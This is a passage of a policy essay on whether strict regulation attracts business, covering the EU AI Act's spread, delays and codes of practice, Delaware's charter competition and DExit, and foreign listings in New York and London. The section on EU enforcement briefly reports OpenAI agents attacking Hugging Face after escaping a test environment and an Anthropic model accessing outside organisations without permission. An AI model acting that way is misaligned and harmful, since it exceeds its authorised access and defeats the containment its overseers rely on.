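Nobody can yet check the forecasts for high-risk systems, because the EU has delayed those rules until at least December 2027. The disclosure rules show early signs of spreading. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* reports that Anthropic will put a hidden watermark in text from future Claude models to comply with the Act. The watermark seems to apply to the models themselves rather than only to a European version. A consultant told Axios that transparency notices had already spread, and that watermarks could also help companies defend themselves in court.

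The best-known evidence since then is a July 2026 analysis of 2,973 companies worldwide by the Thomson Reuters Foundation, the news company's charitable arm. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reports that 47 per cent of the companies that cited the Act in their disclosures had their headquarters outside the EU. Of these, 35 per cent were American, the largest national share.

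Only 13 per cent of the companies, about 386, had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53 per cent of those, about 205, cited the Act. The 47 per cent from outside the EU therefore amounts to roughly 96 companies, or about 3 per cent of the whole sample. About 34 of them were American.

A citation also does not show that a company follows the Act voluntarily. Hajdari writes that nearly half of the citing companies have no legal obligation to follow it, but the Act binds foreign companies that sell AI in the EU. An American software company with German customers may cite the Act because it must obey it. The foreign citers were mostly in information technology, communications and finance, and many were in Britain, Switzerland and Norway, as one would expect if they cited the Act to keep selling in Europe.

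A citation also doesn't show what a company does. According to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*, the Foundation collected its data from public disclosures and survey responses. In the same project, Thomson Reuters found that 72 per cent of companies did not assess their AI's impact. Hajdari reports that only 12.4 per cent had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions.

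Even companies clearly bound by the law have only partly complied. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported in April 2026 that some had published only a paragraph or two, presumably because the Commission could not yet punish them. When enforcement began that August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here!* found 39 summaries and 20 missing. Only one of the 39 came from a Chinese developer, MiniMax.

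Few governments have copied the Act. CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic policy, found that Peru had passed similar laws and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting them. This count may be slightly low, since Greenleaf's list of imitators also includes Chile. But Canada's bill had already lapsed in January 2025, and industry pressure had already weakened Brazil's. Norway is adopting the Act itself, but it belongs to the EU's single market by treaty. South Korea borrowed the Act's language of risk and transparency but doesn't require outside audits, and its maximum fine is about €21,000. CEPA attributes the low uptake to the Act's complexity and the cost of proving compliance before a product goes on sale.

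### Would it be good for the EU if the Act spread?

Almada and Radu argue that the Act's spread abroad could undermine the EU's aims. The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it power, so it wrote the Act under its power to regulate the single market. It modelled the Act on product-safety law, which treats risk as the probability of an accident multiplied by its severity. This approach works for a faulty lift but is poorly suited to harm to rights, such as the combined effect of many practices that each do little damage. If companies and governments abroad take compliance with the Act as proof that AI respects people's rights, they may stop looking for the harms it misses.

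They call this the Brussels side-effect, and their clearest example is the Council of Europe's treaty on AI. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU, and its negotiations started from broad principles such as dignity and equality. The EU pressed for a text compatible with its AI Act. They argue that this threatened to spread the Act's shortcomings to countries that could have adopted better rules.

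Crum argues instead that governments facing an uncertain technology watch one another and copy whatever seems to work, and that the EU learns from others in return. On this view the Act is one experiment among several, and other countries will not copy all its faults. Almada and Radu partly agree, since other legislatures do not share the EU's legal limits and can add rules on rights. Switzerland has done roughly what Crum's theory predicts. According to CEPA, it declined to copy the Act and is adjusting its existing laws to follow the Council of Europe's convention. Since so few copies of the Act are in force, companies that treat compliance as sufficient seem a greater danger than parliaments that copy it.

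Copying only the Act would leave other gaps. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* examined nine malicious uses of AI. It found that the Act covered only state surveillance extensively, four others partly, and the remaining four, which included biological and chemical weapons, barely at all. Other EU laws already punish many such crimes, so a country that copied the Act without them would have much less protection than the EU has.

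### What the EU delayed, and who wanted the delay

Most of the EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but five weeks earlier EU governments gave final approval to a law that postponed them. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, now have until 2 December 2027. The deadline for systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the Council of the EU's announcement of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence*, the law also exempts machinery from direct application of the Act and lets the Commission limit the Act where rules for other products already have similar requirements.

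The same law tightened the Act in one respect, by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Elcano Royal Institute had listed the lack of such a ban among the Act's gaps. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the duty to mark AI-generated content began to apply on the same day to systems already on sale before August.

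Pressure for simplification came from several directions. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), by the Brussels research centre CERRE, which received support for the project from Amazon and Microsoft, traces much of it to Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister. Draghi's September 2024 report on European competitiveness called for rolling back the Act only months after the EU had adopted it. EU leaders followed that autumn with a call for a "simplification revolution". According to Crum, the Trump administration and European companies and politicians also pressed the Commission to slow down.

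The Council presented the change as a step towards a more competitive EU, which is hard to reconcile with López's claim that Europe's AI rules already make it competitive. The EU's defenders reasonably reply that the delay was partly to give standards bodies time to write the technical standards companies need to comply, and that companies gain nothing from a strict rule they do not know how to follow. Even so, customers will pay more for supervised AI only if they believe the supervision will start on time. Postponements of 12 to 16 months also penalise the companies that prepared early, because their rivals now have more time to comply.

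### What the EU can enforce now

The delay did not affect general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from their developers, evaluate the models, restrict their availability and impose fines (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

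The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face soon tested these powers. In September a Commission spokesman said that Brussels could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed information requests to OpenAI and to Anthropic, after an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations without permission. Euronews reported that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

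Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act mainly regulates AI that companies offer in Europe, but the OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment. California's attorney general could sue over how OpenAI runs its tests partly because the company is in the state. The EU has higher fines and explicit power over AI models, but the laboratories are mostly outside Europe.

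### Who signed the codes of practice

The Act describes the duties of model developers only in general terms, so independent experts drafted a code of practice that explains how to meet them. The Commission published it in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers can choose whether to sign, but they must still meet the Act's duties. CERRE notes that the AI Office worked out the code partly in a forum with a few developers, most of them American.

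Kroet (2025) counted 26 early signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral among those that accepted the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is consistent with its objection to California's law on disclosing training data. Meta refused to sign, claiming the code restricted innovation. No major Chinese developer is on the list.

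The signatures show that most leading Western developers preferred cooperating with the EU to giving up its market. They are weaker evidence that the developers welcomed the rules. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

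A second code, on marking AI-generated content, attracted more support. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories by 18 November, including Meta, which evidently did not object to every European rule. The Commission says organisations can use the code to demonstrate compliance wherever they operate, so a company in Tokyo can advertise its adherence as easily as one in Paris.

### Products withheld from Europeans

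Companies can also keep particular products out of Europe, which costs them much less than leaving. In June 2026 Apple announced that its new assistant, Siri AI, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU, and gave no date for its arrival. Apple claimed that regulators had rejected all its proposals (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*), while the Commission blamed Apple (ABC News, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). By October, the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman thought that the delay would last at least another five months and that Apple was using it to put pressure on Brussels (van Genabith, 2026, *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*).

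Apple's dispute is over the Digital Markets Act, not the AI Act. The Digital Markets Act is a competition law that requires the largest platforms to open their systems to rivals. In the other well-known cases, Meta delayed its social network Threads in the EU because of the same law, and OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 after an order from the privacy regulator. These cases show that companies will withhold products from a market as large as the EU's, but not that AI safety rules cause them to. Companies have also backed away from bigger threats, as when OpenAI said in May 2023 that it had no plans to leave Europe, shortly after its chief executive had raised the possibility.

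When a company withholds a product from Europe, it weakens the Brussels effect because it has no compliant version to sell elsewhere. European companies also cannot use the product or build on it, a loss that investment figures do not measure.

### Has "trustworthy AI" brought companies or capital to Europe?

The EU had made "trustworthy AI" its brand before it had an AI law, and its expert group published guidelines under that name in 2019. Almada and Radu describe a strategy to make the EU a "world-class AI hub" and to ensure that AI there is safe and trustworthy. Bradford thought the EU might gain a commercial advantage if consumers preferred AI that met high standards.

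Europe has not so far attracted AI investment to match its reputation for trustworthiness. The Elcano Royal Institute puts private AI investment in the United States in 2024 at more than five times Europe's, and the gap widened in 2025. A few very large American deals explain much of the gap, so the figures do not show that European rules drove investors away, but they make it unlikely that trust brings Europe much extra investment. Electricity and demand for computing do more than the AI Act to attract foreign data-centre projects to the EU.

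European rules do directly benefit firms that help others comply. *Trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act Market Analysis*, published by the German research centre DFKI, lists demand for governance services created by regulation among the forces behind Europe's AI market. It also lists regulatory complexity among the barriers to adopting AI. Companies that need help complying bear the cost, as they did when the GDPR created demand for privacy tools.

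The brand helps European companies less if buyers can get the same standard of governance from companies elsewhere, such as in the United States, and Hajdari's report suggests they can. Among companies that cited the Act, those based outside the EU did better than European ones on basics such as having an AI strategy and board oversight, though European companies offered more training.

### Why the EU's rules can spread without attracting companies

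Suppose the company that earned 73 by selling one compliant product everywhere is in California and is considering a move to Munich. European customers now pay it an extra 3 because they trust the Act, so it earns 76 if it stays. If it moves, it still pays 5 to comply and still receives the extra 3, so it earns 76 minus the cost of moving. The Act has changed what the company sells and brought it extra revenue, but has given it no reason to be in Europe.

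This follows from Bradford's fourth condition. The Act's duties apply to AI that Europeans use, so a company cannot avoid them by leaving Europe and does not need to move there to earn whatever trust they create.

The Brussels effect can still help the EU keep the companies it has. CER points out that when companies apply European rules worldwide, consumers everywhere share the cost. It thinks the EU increasingly relies on this to keep its standards high and still attract investment. Foreign rivals that sell in Europe also bear the cost of complying, so a European company that sells worldwide is not at a disadvantage. Young companies that sell mainly at home have less protection, as the fall in venture deals after the GDPR suggested.

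As Smuha argued, European companies might also gain by learning the rules first and then selling in countries that adopt them later. But few countries have copied the Act, and the EU's own delay has given foreign companies more time to catch up.

The Act comes closest to rewarding companies for being in Europe by requiring member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, which could give local companies early contact with the officials who will judge their products. The simplification law gave governments until August 2027 to set them up.

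## What does Delaware's success with company charters show?

Delaware is the best-known example of a place that attracts business through its law. Its company law applies only to companies that choose it, whereas California and the EU regulate companies that sell there, wherever those companies are based. By 2024, about two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies had chosen Delaware's law. The state has only about a million people, so few of these companies need its customers.

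### How a company picks its law

Each American state writes its own company law, which governs relations between managers and shareholders, such as how shareholders elect directors and when they can sue them. Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts apply the law of the state that issued the company's charter, its founding document, even if the company has no office there. In *The Market for Corporate Law Redux*, Romano (2014) treats company law as a product that states sell, with an annual franchise tax as the price.

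A company can also change its state of incorporation without moving any employees. Jackson Walker's *The Rise of ‘DExit’* explains that shareholders usually vote on the move, and the company then files papers to convert into a company of the new state or merge into one. Its duties to workers, customers and neighbours stay much the same, since they depend on where it operates and sells.

Delaware gets tax revenue and legal work from the companies chartered there, but few of their offices and factories. Franchise taxes provided an average of 17 per cent of the state's tax revenue between 1966 and 2000, and at least 20 per cent from 1992. The travel website TripAdvisor paid about $250,725 in franchise tax for 2022, according to *DExit* (Jetley and Mulford). In Nevada it expected to pay a $500 licence fee and $1,225 to file its list of directors. *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law*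 (Kahan and Kamar, 2002) estimates that Delaware's lawyers earned about $35,000 more in 1990, on average, than the state's general income and population would predict.

### Do managers or investors decide?

In 1974 the law professor William Cary argued that competition for charters was making company law worse. Managers choose where a company registers, so a state that wants the fees will write laws that managers like. Cary thought Delaware had won by being lenient with managers. He called this a "race for the bottom" and proposed federal minimum standards.

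Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for companies that chose bad law. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year, and a lax state lets its managers take $10 million for themselves. If investors value a company at ten times what they receive, they will pay $1 billion for it under strict law and $900 million under lax law. The company in the lax state must sell more shares to raise the same money. A rival could also buy it for a little over $900 million, dismiss the managers, move the charter to the strict state and own a company worth $1 billion. Managers who want to keep their jobs should therefore prefer the strict state.

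In Winter's argument, investors rather than customers pay a trust premium. The argument depends on investors noticing differences between states' laws and on rivals being free to take over badly run companies. Foreign companies that list their shares in a strict financial centre use a similar approach, called bonding, to reassure investors.

### Why companies trust Delaware not to change its law

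A company that registers in a state relies on laws that the legislature can change. The state could collect fees for years and then rewrite the law to the company's disadvantage, and the company might have no legal remedy. Romano argues that Delaware succeeded because it made such a change unlikely.

Delaware's dependence on franchise tax is one safeguard, since the state would struggle to pay for public services if its companies left. A large state could not easily copy this, because charter fees would be a small part of its budget. Delaware also has a specialised court for company disputes, the Court of Chancery, and a large stock of past decisions that help lawyers predict rulings. The court and these decisions have little use outside the charter business. The state's constitution also requires a two-thirds vote in both houses of the legislature to change company law. New Jersey was the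 leading state for charters until it changed the direction of its law early in the twentieth century, which let Delaware replace it.

Delaware's lead also reinforces itself. More companies bring more court cases, which make the law more predictable, and more tax revenue, which gives the state more reason to keep companies happy.

Companies seem to value this predictability more than strictness. Romano studied more than 500 listed companies that changed their state of incorporation between 1960 and 1982. Nearly three-quarters moved in connection with a sale of shares, a merger or acquisition, or a defence against a takeover, and more than 85 per cent of those moved to Delaware. Such deals make shareholder lawsuits more likely, so a company planning one has good reason to want law that its lawyers can interpret with confidence.

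Delaware has also kept its companies by relaxing its law. In 1985 its supreme court held that directors had breached their duty by approving a merger without properly checking the price. The ruling added to alarm over a growing shortage of insurance for directors. Delaware then let companies limit or remove directors' liability for such carelessness if their charters said so. By 1987, 35 states had reduced directors' exposure to lawsuits, and several recorded that they wanted to stop local companies leaving for Delaware. Romano doesn't regard this as a race to the bottom, because most states copied Delaware's optional version and not Indiana's, which removed liability for negligence altogether. Shareholders also voted overwhelmingly to use the option.

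### Are Delaware companies worth more?

If investors value Delaware's law, a company's share price should rise when the company announces a move there. Economists test this with event studies, which compare the price after an announcement with the price expected from general market movements. Romano lists eight such studies of companies that changed states, mostly to Delaware. All eight found gains, averaging 1.28 per cent, though not all were statistically significant. For a company worth $1 billion, that is $12.8 million, or about 50 years of the tax that TripAdvisor paid. But companies often change states as part of a larger plan, and investors may be reacting to the plan. When Romano grouped companies by type of plan, the gains did not differ significantly between groups.

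Robert Daines's *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (2001) compared companies in different states instead. It measured their value by Tobin's Q, a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. Between 1981 and 1996, Delaware companies had a Q about 5 per cent higher than similar companies elsewhere, and the difference was significant in 12 of the 16 years. Delaware companies were also more likely to receive takeover bids, as we would expect from Winter's argument if Delaware law left badly run companies open to takeover.

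The premium did not last. Subramanian (2002), in *The Disappearing Delaware Effect*, found that Delaware companies were worth 2 to 3 per cent more from 1991 to 1996 but not significantly more after that. The 2004 version of the study found that only small Delaware companies had been worth more, and only until 1996. Larger ones, which made up 98 per cent of the sample by size, had no premium in any year from 1991 to 2002.

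Subramanian suggested two explanations for the lost premium. The state's courts may have strengthened boards' power to refuse takeover bids in the mid-1990s, making Delaware law more like that of other states. Or companies may have found other ways to discipline managers, such as paying them in shares, and so could get the same benefit without strict law.

Even the original 5 per cent may not have come from the law. SMU Corporate Governance Initiative's *Corporate Law History* reports that Robert Anderson and Jeffery Manns later argued that good companies tend to choose Delaware rather than becoming good because of it, and that Robert Bartlett and Frank Partnoy found errors in how researchers had measured Tobin's Q. Research summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Delaware Incorporation Affect Firm Value?* (2015) points the other way, because investors demanded a higher return from companies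 that registered outside their home state, including in Delaware, though local favouritism and geography may explain part of this.

Delaware kept most of its companies throughout, so a jurisdiction can stay popular without a measurable premium. Lawyers' habits may be part of the reason. Daines found that companies with a national law firm were more likely to be incorporated in Delaware when they went public than those with a local one. The legal scholar Robert Rhee argues that large companies choose Delaware mainly out of professional convention.

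### Laws that protect managers from takeovers

Most companies register either in Delaware or in the state where they have their headquarters. In 2003, Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen counted how many of five types of law against hostile takeovers each state had, and found that states with more of them kept more of their local companies. Companies that left home for somewhere other than Delaware also tended to choose states with more of these laws. Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell used such evidence against the defenders of state competition. If managers choose states that block takeovers, they escape the punishment that Winter's argument relies on.

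Romano replies that companies consider much more than takeover law. When two other studies accounted for more features of each state, such as how well it kept its code up to date, how flexible its statutes were and how good its courts were, the apparent effect of takeover laws disappeared. States with the harshest takeover laws also kept fewer companies than states with milder ones. When Pennsylvania passed an especially severe law, investors pressured managers, and most of the state's listed companies opted out.

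But Romano accepts that competition has worked badly for takeover laws. A study of 40 such laws in 26 states found that share prices fell by an average of 0.4 per cent when newspapers first reported them. Delaware adopted takeover laws later than many other states and made them milder. Romano argues that this is because other states' legislators often acted to protect one large local employer, whereas most Delaware companies have no workforce there and none is important enough to demand its own law.

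Governments that regulate AI are more often in the position of states other than Delaware. A country that hosts a laboratory could lose jobs and tax revenue if a single company left, as Newsom's fears for California's AI industry suggest. A government may find it easier to be impartial towards thousands of companies that exist in its territory only on paper.

### How much do states compete?

Kahan and Kamar argued that states other than Delaware barely compete for listed companies because they have little to gain. They calculated that, apart from Delaware, only Georgia would earn more than $1,000 a year in tax from a hypothetical company with $600 million of assets and no business in the state. Nevada, supposedly Delaware's main rival, earned an average of about $26,200 a year from all its listed companies. Even if Georgia had attracted 2,000 listed companies, about a fifth of the market,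 it would have earned less than $9 million a year.

The states' behaviour suggests they do compete, but mostly to keep the companies they have. Romano calls this defensive competition. For example, states rushed to protect directors after 1985. Delaware could lose companies to a state that updated its law faster, even if that state never tried to replace it as the leader.

The legal scholar Mark Roe argues that Delaware's real rival is the federal government. Congress can override state company law, so in his view Delaware keeps its law within limits that Congress will tolerate. Romano objects that this claim can't be disproved, because any Delaware law that Congress leaves alone would count as evidence that Congress approved of it. When Delaware was drafting a law on hostile takeovers in the late 1980s, federal securities officials opposed it and warned that federal law would override it.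 Delaware passed it anyway, and most of the debate was about companies that might leave for other states. Congress has also rarely intervened in company law, and usually after a financial crisis. It has shown much more interest in overriding state AI laws, so Roe's argument may describe AI better than company law.

### Nevada's offer to managers

Nevada has attracted companies from other states by protecting their managers from lawsuits. Michal Barzuza argued in 2012 that this was market segmentation, a lasting division in which Delaware serves companies that want stronger shareholder protection and Nevada serves those that want weaker protection. Nevada raised its fees as it won more companies, though they remained lower than Delaware's, so some companies were evidently willing to pay for what it offered.

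It is unclear whether Nevada's lax corporate law hurts investors. Barzuza and David Smith found that Nevada companies had to correct their published accounts more often than similar Delaware companies. But Nevada companies had a Tobin's Q (the ratio of market value to the replacement cost of assets) no lower than that of companies in other states outside Delaware. The legal scholar Larry Ribstein thought that Nevada suited small, young companies, which cannot afford elaborate accounting controls or frequent lawsuits. In *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value?* (2017), Eldar found no convincing evidence that a Nevada charter lowers share prices.

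Lax and strict jurisdictions can coexist for a long time. Nevada succeeded without having to tighten its law in response to Delaware's reputation, and Delaware kept most of its companies.

### The Musk ruling and the departures

In January 2024 the head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, Kathaleen McCormick, cancelled Tesla's $56 billion pay package for its chief executive, Elon Musk. McCormick ruled that Tesla's board had not met the strict fairness standard that Delaware applies to deals between a company and a controlling shareholder. Musk urged people never to register a company in Delaware, and Tesla moved its charter to Texas on 13 June 2024. That December, McCormick refused to restore the package even though shareholders had approved it a second time, and awarded $345 million to the lawyers who had brought the case, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Is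 “DExit” real?* (2026). The state's supreme court later overturned the cancellation.

For a time, Delaware's courts also made it harder for companies to leave. In February 2024 a judge let TripAdvisor's shareholders challenge its move to Nevada, because the move could protect the company's controlling shareholder from lawsuits. SMU Corporate Governance Initiative's *The cohort-wide picture* (2026) reports that Delaware's supreme court reversed that ruling a year later and told judges to defer to the board's decision. Had the ruling stood, the difficulty of leaving could have kept some companies in Delaware, but it might also have deterred founders from incorporating there.

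In March 2025, the legislature responded to the departures with a law called SB 21. It gave companies clearer ways to approve deals with their directors and controlling shareholders, overturned much of the case law behind the Musk ruling, and limited shareholders' right to inspect company records. *The U.S. Reincorporation Race*, by the shareholder-voting adviser ISS, calls the law an explicit attempt to stop companies leaving and protect the state's revenue. Critics called it the "Billionaire's Bill", according to Husch Blackwell's *DEXIT*. *Should Corporate Law Go Private?* (2025) argues that interest groups shaped the law in ways that seem inconsistent with protecting Delaware's charter business. The state's supreme court upheld the law in February 2026.

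Texas and Nevada changed their laws two months after Delaware did. Texas wrote into statute that courts should normally defer to directors' decisions. It also let companies require shareholders to own a minimum stake, of up to 3 per cent, before suing on the company's behalf. When Tesla moved to Texas, 3 per cent of its shares were worth about $17 billion. Nevada narrowed the duties of controlling shareholders, who now need only avoid improperly pressing directors to breach their own duties. Both states also let companies give up jury trials in disputes between managers and shareholders.

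Delaware's response weakens the case for competing on strictness. A court enforced a strict rule against a powerful shareholder, a few prominent companies left, and within 14 months the legislature had loosened it despite the two-thirds requirement. Delaware's dependence on franchise tax, which Romano counts as a reason to trust the state, also gave it a reason to relax the rule.

### Is Delaware losing its companies?

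The answer depends on which companies one counts. Analysis Group, a consultancy, publishes updates in *DExit Trends* on large listed companies that change their state of incorporation. Jenkins (2026), in *DExit*, reports figures from the investment bank Houlihan Lokey on companies going public. Verstein, in *An Update on DExit, from the Corporate Census*, counts every new company, most of which never list their shares. Anderson (2026), in *The race for corporate America*, gives the number of announced moves to Nevada and Texas.

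| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis Group | Listed companies worth at least $250 million that changed states, January 2024 to 1 July 2026 | 33 left Delaware and 5 joined |
| Jenkins | Companies listing for the first time | Delaware's share fell from over 80% in 2022–24 to just under 62% in 2025 |
| Analysis Group | First-time listings worth more than $250 million | Delaware's share was 77% in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026 |
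| Verstein | All new Delaware corporations, up to October 2025 | About 30% more in 2025 than in 2024 |
| Anderson | Announced moves to Nevada and Texas | 36 in 2025 and 29 in the first half of 2026 |

Delaware's net loss of large companies is 28 on these figures, or 27 according to Analysis Group. That is less than 1 per cent of the 3,579 American companies of that size on the two main stock exchanges. But Delaware had gained four such companies in 2022–23, and the companies that left include Tesla, the computer maker Dell and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Of the 16 companies that had left by mid-2025, ten had a shareholder with at least a third of the votes, which is the kind of company the Musk ruling was about.

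The two figures for new listings in 2025 probably differ because Analysis Group leaves out companies worth less than $250 million, and small companies are the most attracted to Nevada. Nevada won nearly 17 per cent of the listings in Houlihan Lokey's data and Texas less than 4 per cent. A single company can also dominate shares measured by value. Delaware had only 7 per cent of the value of large listings in the first half of 2026 because SpaceX, worth $1.77 trillion, listed as a Texas company.

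Delaware averaged 1,090 new corporations a week in 2020–24 and about 300 more a week in 2025, while the rest of the country saw no significant increase. This growth is the best news for Delaware's budget, since private companies provide about two-thirds of its charter revenue. The rise began before the legislature proposed SB 21, so it does not show that founders liked the bill. Verstein suggests that Trump's election may have been a cause.

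Share prices do not show who is right about companies' moves to Texas and Nevada. The SMU Corporate Governance Initiative studied 47 announced moves and found an average share price change of −0.22 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. The sample was too small to reliably detect an average effect below about 1.1 per cent, and the researchers had not yet checked many of the announcement dates.

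### What carries over to AI

With both company charters and AI investment, the people who choose the jurisdiction are often the people its rules restrain. Michael Dell controlled 78 per cent of the votes when Dell's shareholders approved its move to Texas. An AI developer's executives likewise choose where to put a laboratory, while the customers and members of the public whom safety rules protect have no vote. The executives will choose a strict jurisdiction only if someone with money, such as an investor or customer, rewards them for it.

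Investors have less reason to mark down a company's shares for bad safety law than for bad company law. Romano argues that competition over charters works because company law has no significant effects on outsiders. Shareholders bear the cost of bad company law and can pay less for the shares, but the victims of an AI accident may own no shares in the developer. Suppose a safety rule costs a developer 5, brings in 2 of extra sales and prevents expected harm of 20 to strangers. Investors would value the developer 3 higher in a jurisdiction without the rule, although the rule prevents harm worth four times its cost. Winter's reasoning would then favour the jurisdiction without the rule, unless courts made the developer pay for the harm.

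Delaware's way of earning trust also has a drawback for a safety regulator. A small country that drew a fifth of its tax revenue from AI companies could credibly promise not to treat them badly, but its promise to punish them would be much less credible. Outsiders need to believe it would punish the companies before they will pay more for its AI.

Other states have copied Delaware's institutions more easily than its results. In *Business Courts and Firm Performance*, Dammann (2017) lists more than 25 states that set up business courts or similar programmes from 1992 onwards, and none has displaced Delaware. A legislature can copy a statute in months, but judges need years of cases to build expertise and a record of decisions. In Texas, the judges of the new business court serve only two-year terms, and Nevada has only a pilot programme. In *The Delaware Paradigm, Part Three*, Chekroun, Bansal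 and Bansal (2026) expect Delaware to keep companies with many scattered shareholders while Texas and Nevada attract those controlled by one person.

If AI follows the same pattern, a country could copy California's or the EU's safety rules quickly but would need much longer to build a respected supervisor. The first country to build one might keep its lead for decades. But Delaware's lead depends on thousands of disputes between companies and shareholders, and frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so an AI supervisor would build a record slowly. Each new generation of models might also make part of that record obsolete.

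The comparison between company charters and AI laboratories is weakest on how easily each can move. Tesla changed its legal home less than five months after the Delaware ruling that angered Elon Musk, without moving a factory. A laboratory cannot move by filing papers, so it is much less likely than a charter to leave because of a strict rule, and also less likely to come because of one.

Attracting charters would also do little for a government that wants an AI industry. Cerebras, an AI chip designer based in California, went public in 2026 as a Delaware company, but its engineers did not move to Delaware. A lawyer who advises company boards told Anderson that Texas wants companies to bring some of their operations as well as their charters. But many of the large companies that moved their charters to Texas were already based there.

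## Did financial centres gain business from a reputation for sound regulation?

Delaware relaxed its company law when prominent managers objected to it, so its success is a poor guide to whether strict law attracts business. New York's stock exchanges are a better guide, because a foreign company that lists its shares there chooses to accept American securities law on top of its home country's law.

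### Why foreign companies listed in New York

In 1999 the American law professor John Coffee argued that many foreign companies listed in New York because the law there was strict. A family that controls a company in a country with weak courts can promise not to divert the company's money to itself, but outside investors have little reason to believe it. If the company lists in New York, it must disclose more about its finances, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can investigate it, and shareholders can sue it together. The family now has more to lose by breaking its promise, so investors will pay more for the shares. The idea of bonding comes from these foreign listings.

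*Why are Foreign Firms Listed in the U.S. Worth More?*, by Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz, tested the idea with Tobin's Q, the measure of value also used in the Delaware research. At the end of 1997, foreign companies with an American listing had a Q 16.5 per cent higher on average than companies from the same countries without one. The difference was 37 per cent for companies listed on a full exchange, which brings heavier legal duties than other ways of selling shares to Americans. A gap remained after the paper allowed for other differences between companies and countries.

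NBER's *Why Are Foreign Firms Listed In The U.S. Worth More?* (2002), a summary of the research, puts the share of large foreign companies with an American listing at under 10 per cent, which is oddly low if a listing adds so much value. Doidge and colleagues explain this by noting that a listing restrains the same people who decide whether to list. Suppose a family owns 40 per cent of a company whose shares are worth 100 and diverts another 10 to itself, giving it 50 in all. A New York listing would raise the value of the shares to 116.5 but limit the diversion to 2. The family would then have 48.6, so it would refuse, although the other shareholders would have gained 9.9. If the company has good projects that need outside money, the listing might raise the value of the shares to 137. The family would then have 56.8 and would agree to list.

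Companies that list abroad may be worth more because good companies are more likely to list there. *Why are U.S. firms listed in foreign markets worth more?* studied American companies, which are unlikely to list in other countries to find stricter law. Their premium disappeared once the study accounted for their valuations before listing. In a 2005 study of Mexican companies with American listings, Jordan Siegel found that the SEC and shareholders had seldom enforced the law against insiders who took company assets. Companies that behaved well through a downturn did gain better access to capital, which Siegel attributed more to their own record than to American law.

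New York gained trading, fees and legal work from these listings. The companies kept their headquarters, factories and most of their staff at home, much as the companies with Delaware charters did.

### Did stricter law send companies to London?

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom collapsed amid accounting frauds. The act made chief executives certify their companies' accounts and required managers and auditors to report on internal controls. It applied to foreign companies on American exchanges too. Fewer foreign companies listed in New York in the following years, and many people blamed the act. According to NBER's *Is a Listing on the NYSE Less Attractive?*, these critics argued that compliance costs and legal risks had made American rules too onerous.

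Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz (2009), in *Has New York become less competitive than London in global markets?*, examined listings in New York and London from 1990 to 2005. They found that foreign listings had fallen on London's Main Market as well as on American exchanges, a pattern that Sarbanes-Oxley could not easily explain. Fewer foreign companies had the characteristics of those that used to list abroad. After allowing for this change, they found no shortfall in American listings attributable to the act.

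In the working-paper version of their study, Doidge and colleagues found that companies listed in New York, the more strictly regulated city, had a share-value premium that persisted after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They found no premium for a London listing in any year. Companies that listed in the United States went on to raise more capital both there and at home, but companies that listed in London did not.

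London's growth in foreign listings came mainly from its junior market, AIM, which had lighter entry rules. An adviser paid by the company, rather than a regulator, judged whether the company was suitable for AIM. Karolyi said that most of the companies listing in London would not have qualified for New York (World Bank's *SOX shows unique governance benefits*). London and New York served different companies, much as Nevada and Delaware came to do in company law.

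*Long-Term Effect of Sarbanes-Oxley on Cross-Listing Premia* challenges the finding that the act did little harm. It matched foreign companies with similar ones that had no American listing and followed the premium month by month. It found that the average premium of companies subject to the act fell by around 10 per cent, while the premium of foreign companies that traded in America by routes outside the act fluctuated without a similar fall. An earlier study it cites found the losses concentrated among smaller, more profitable and better governed companies. That pattern makes sense if a rule with high fixed costs burdens small companies most, and if well-governed companies have the least need to prove themselves.

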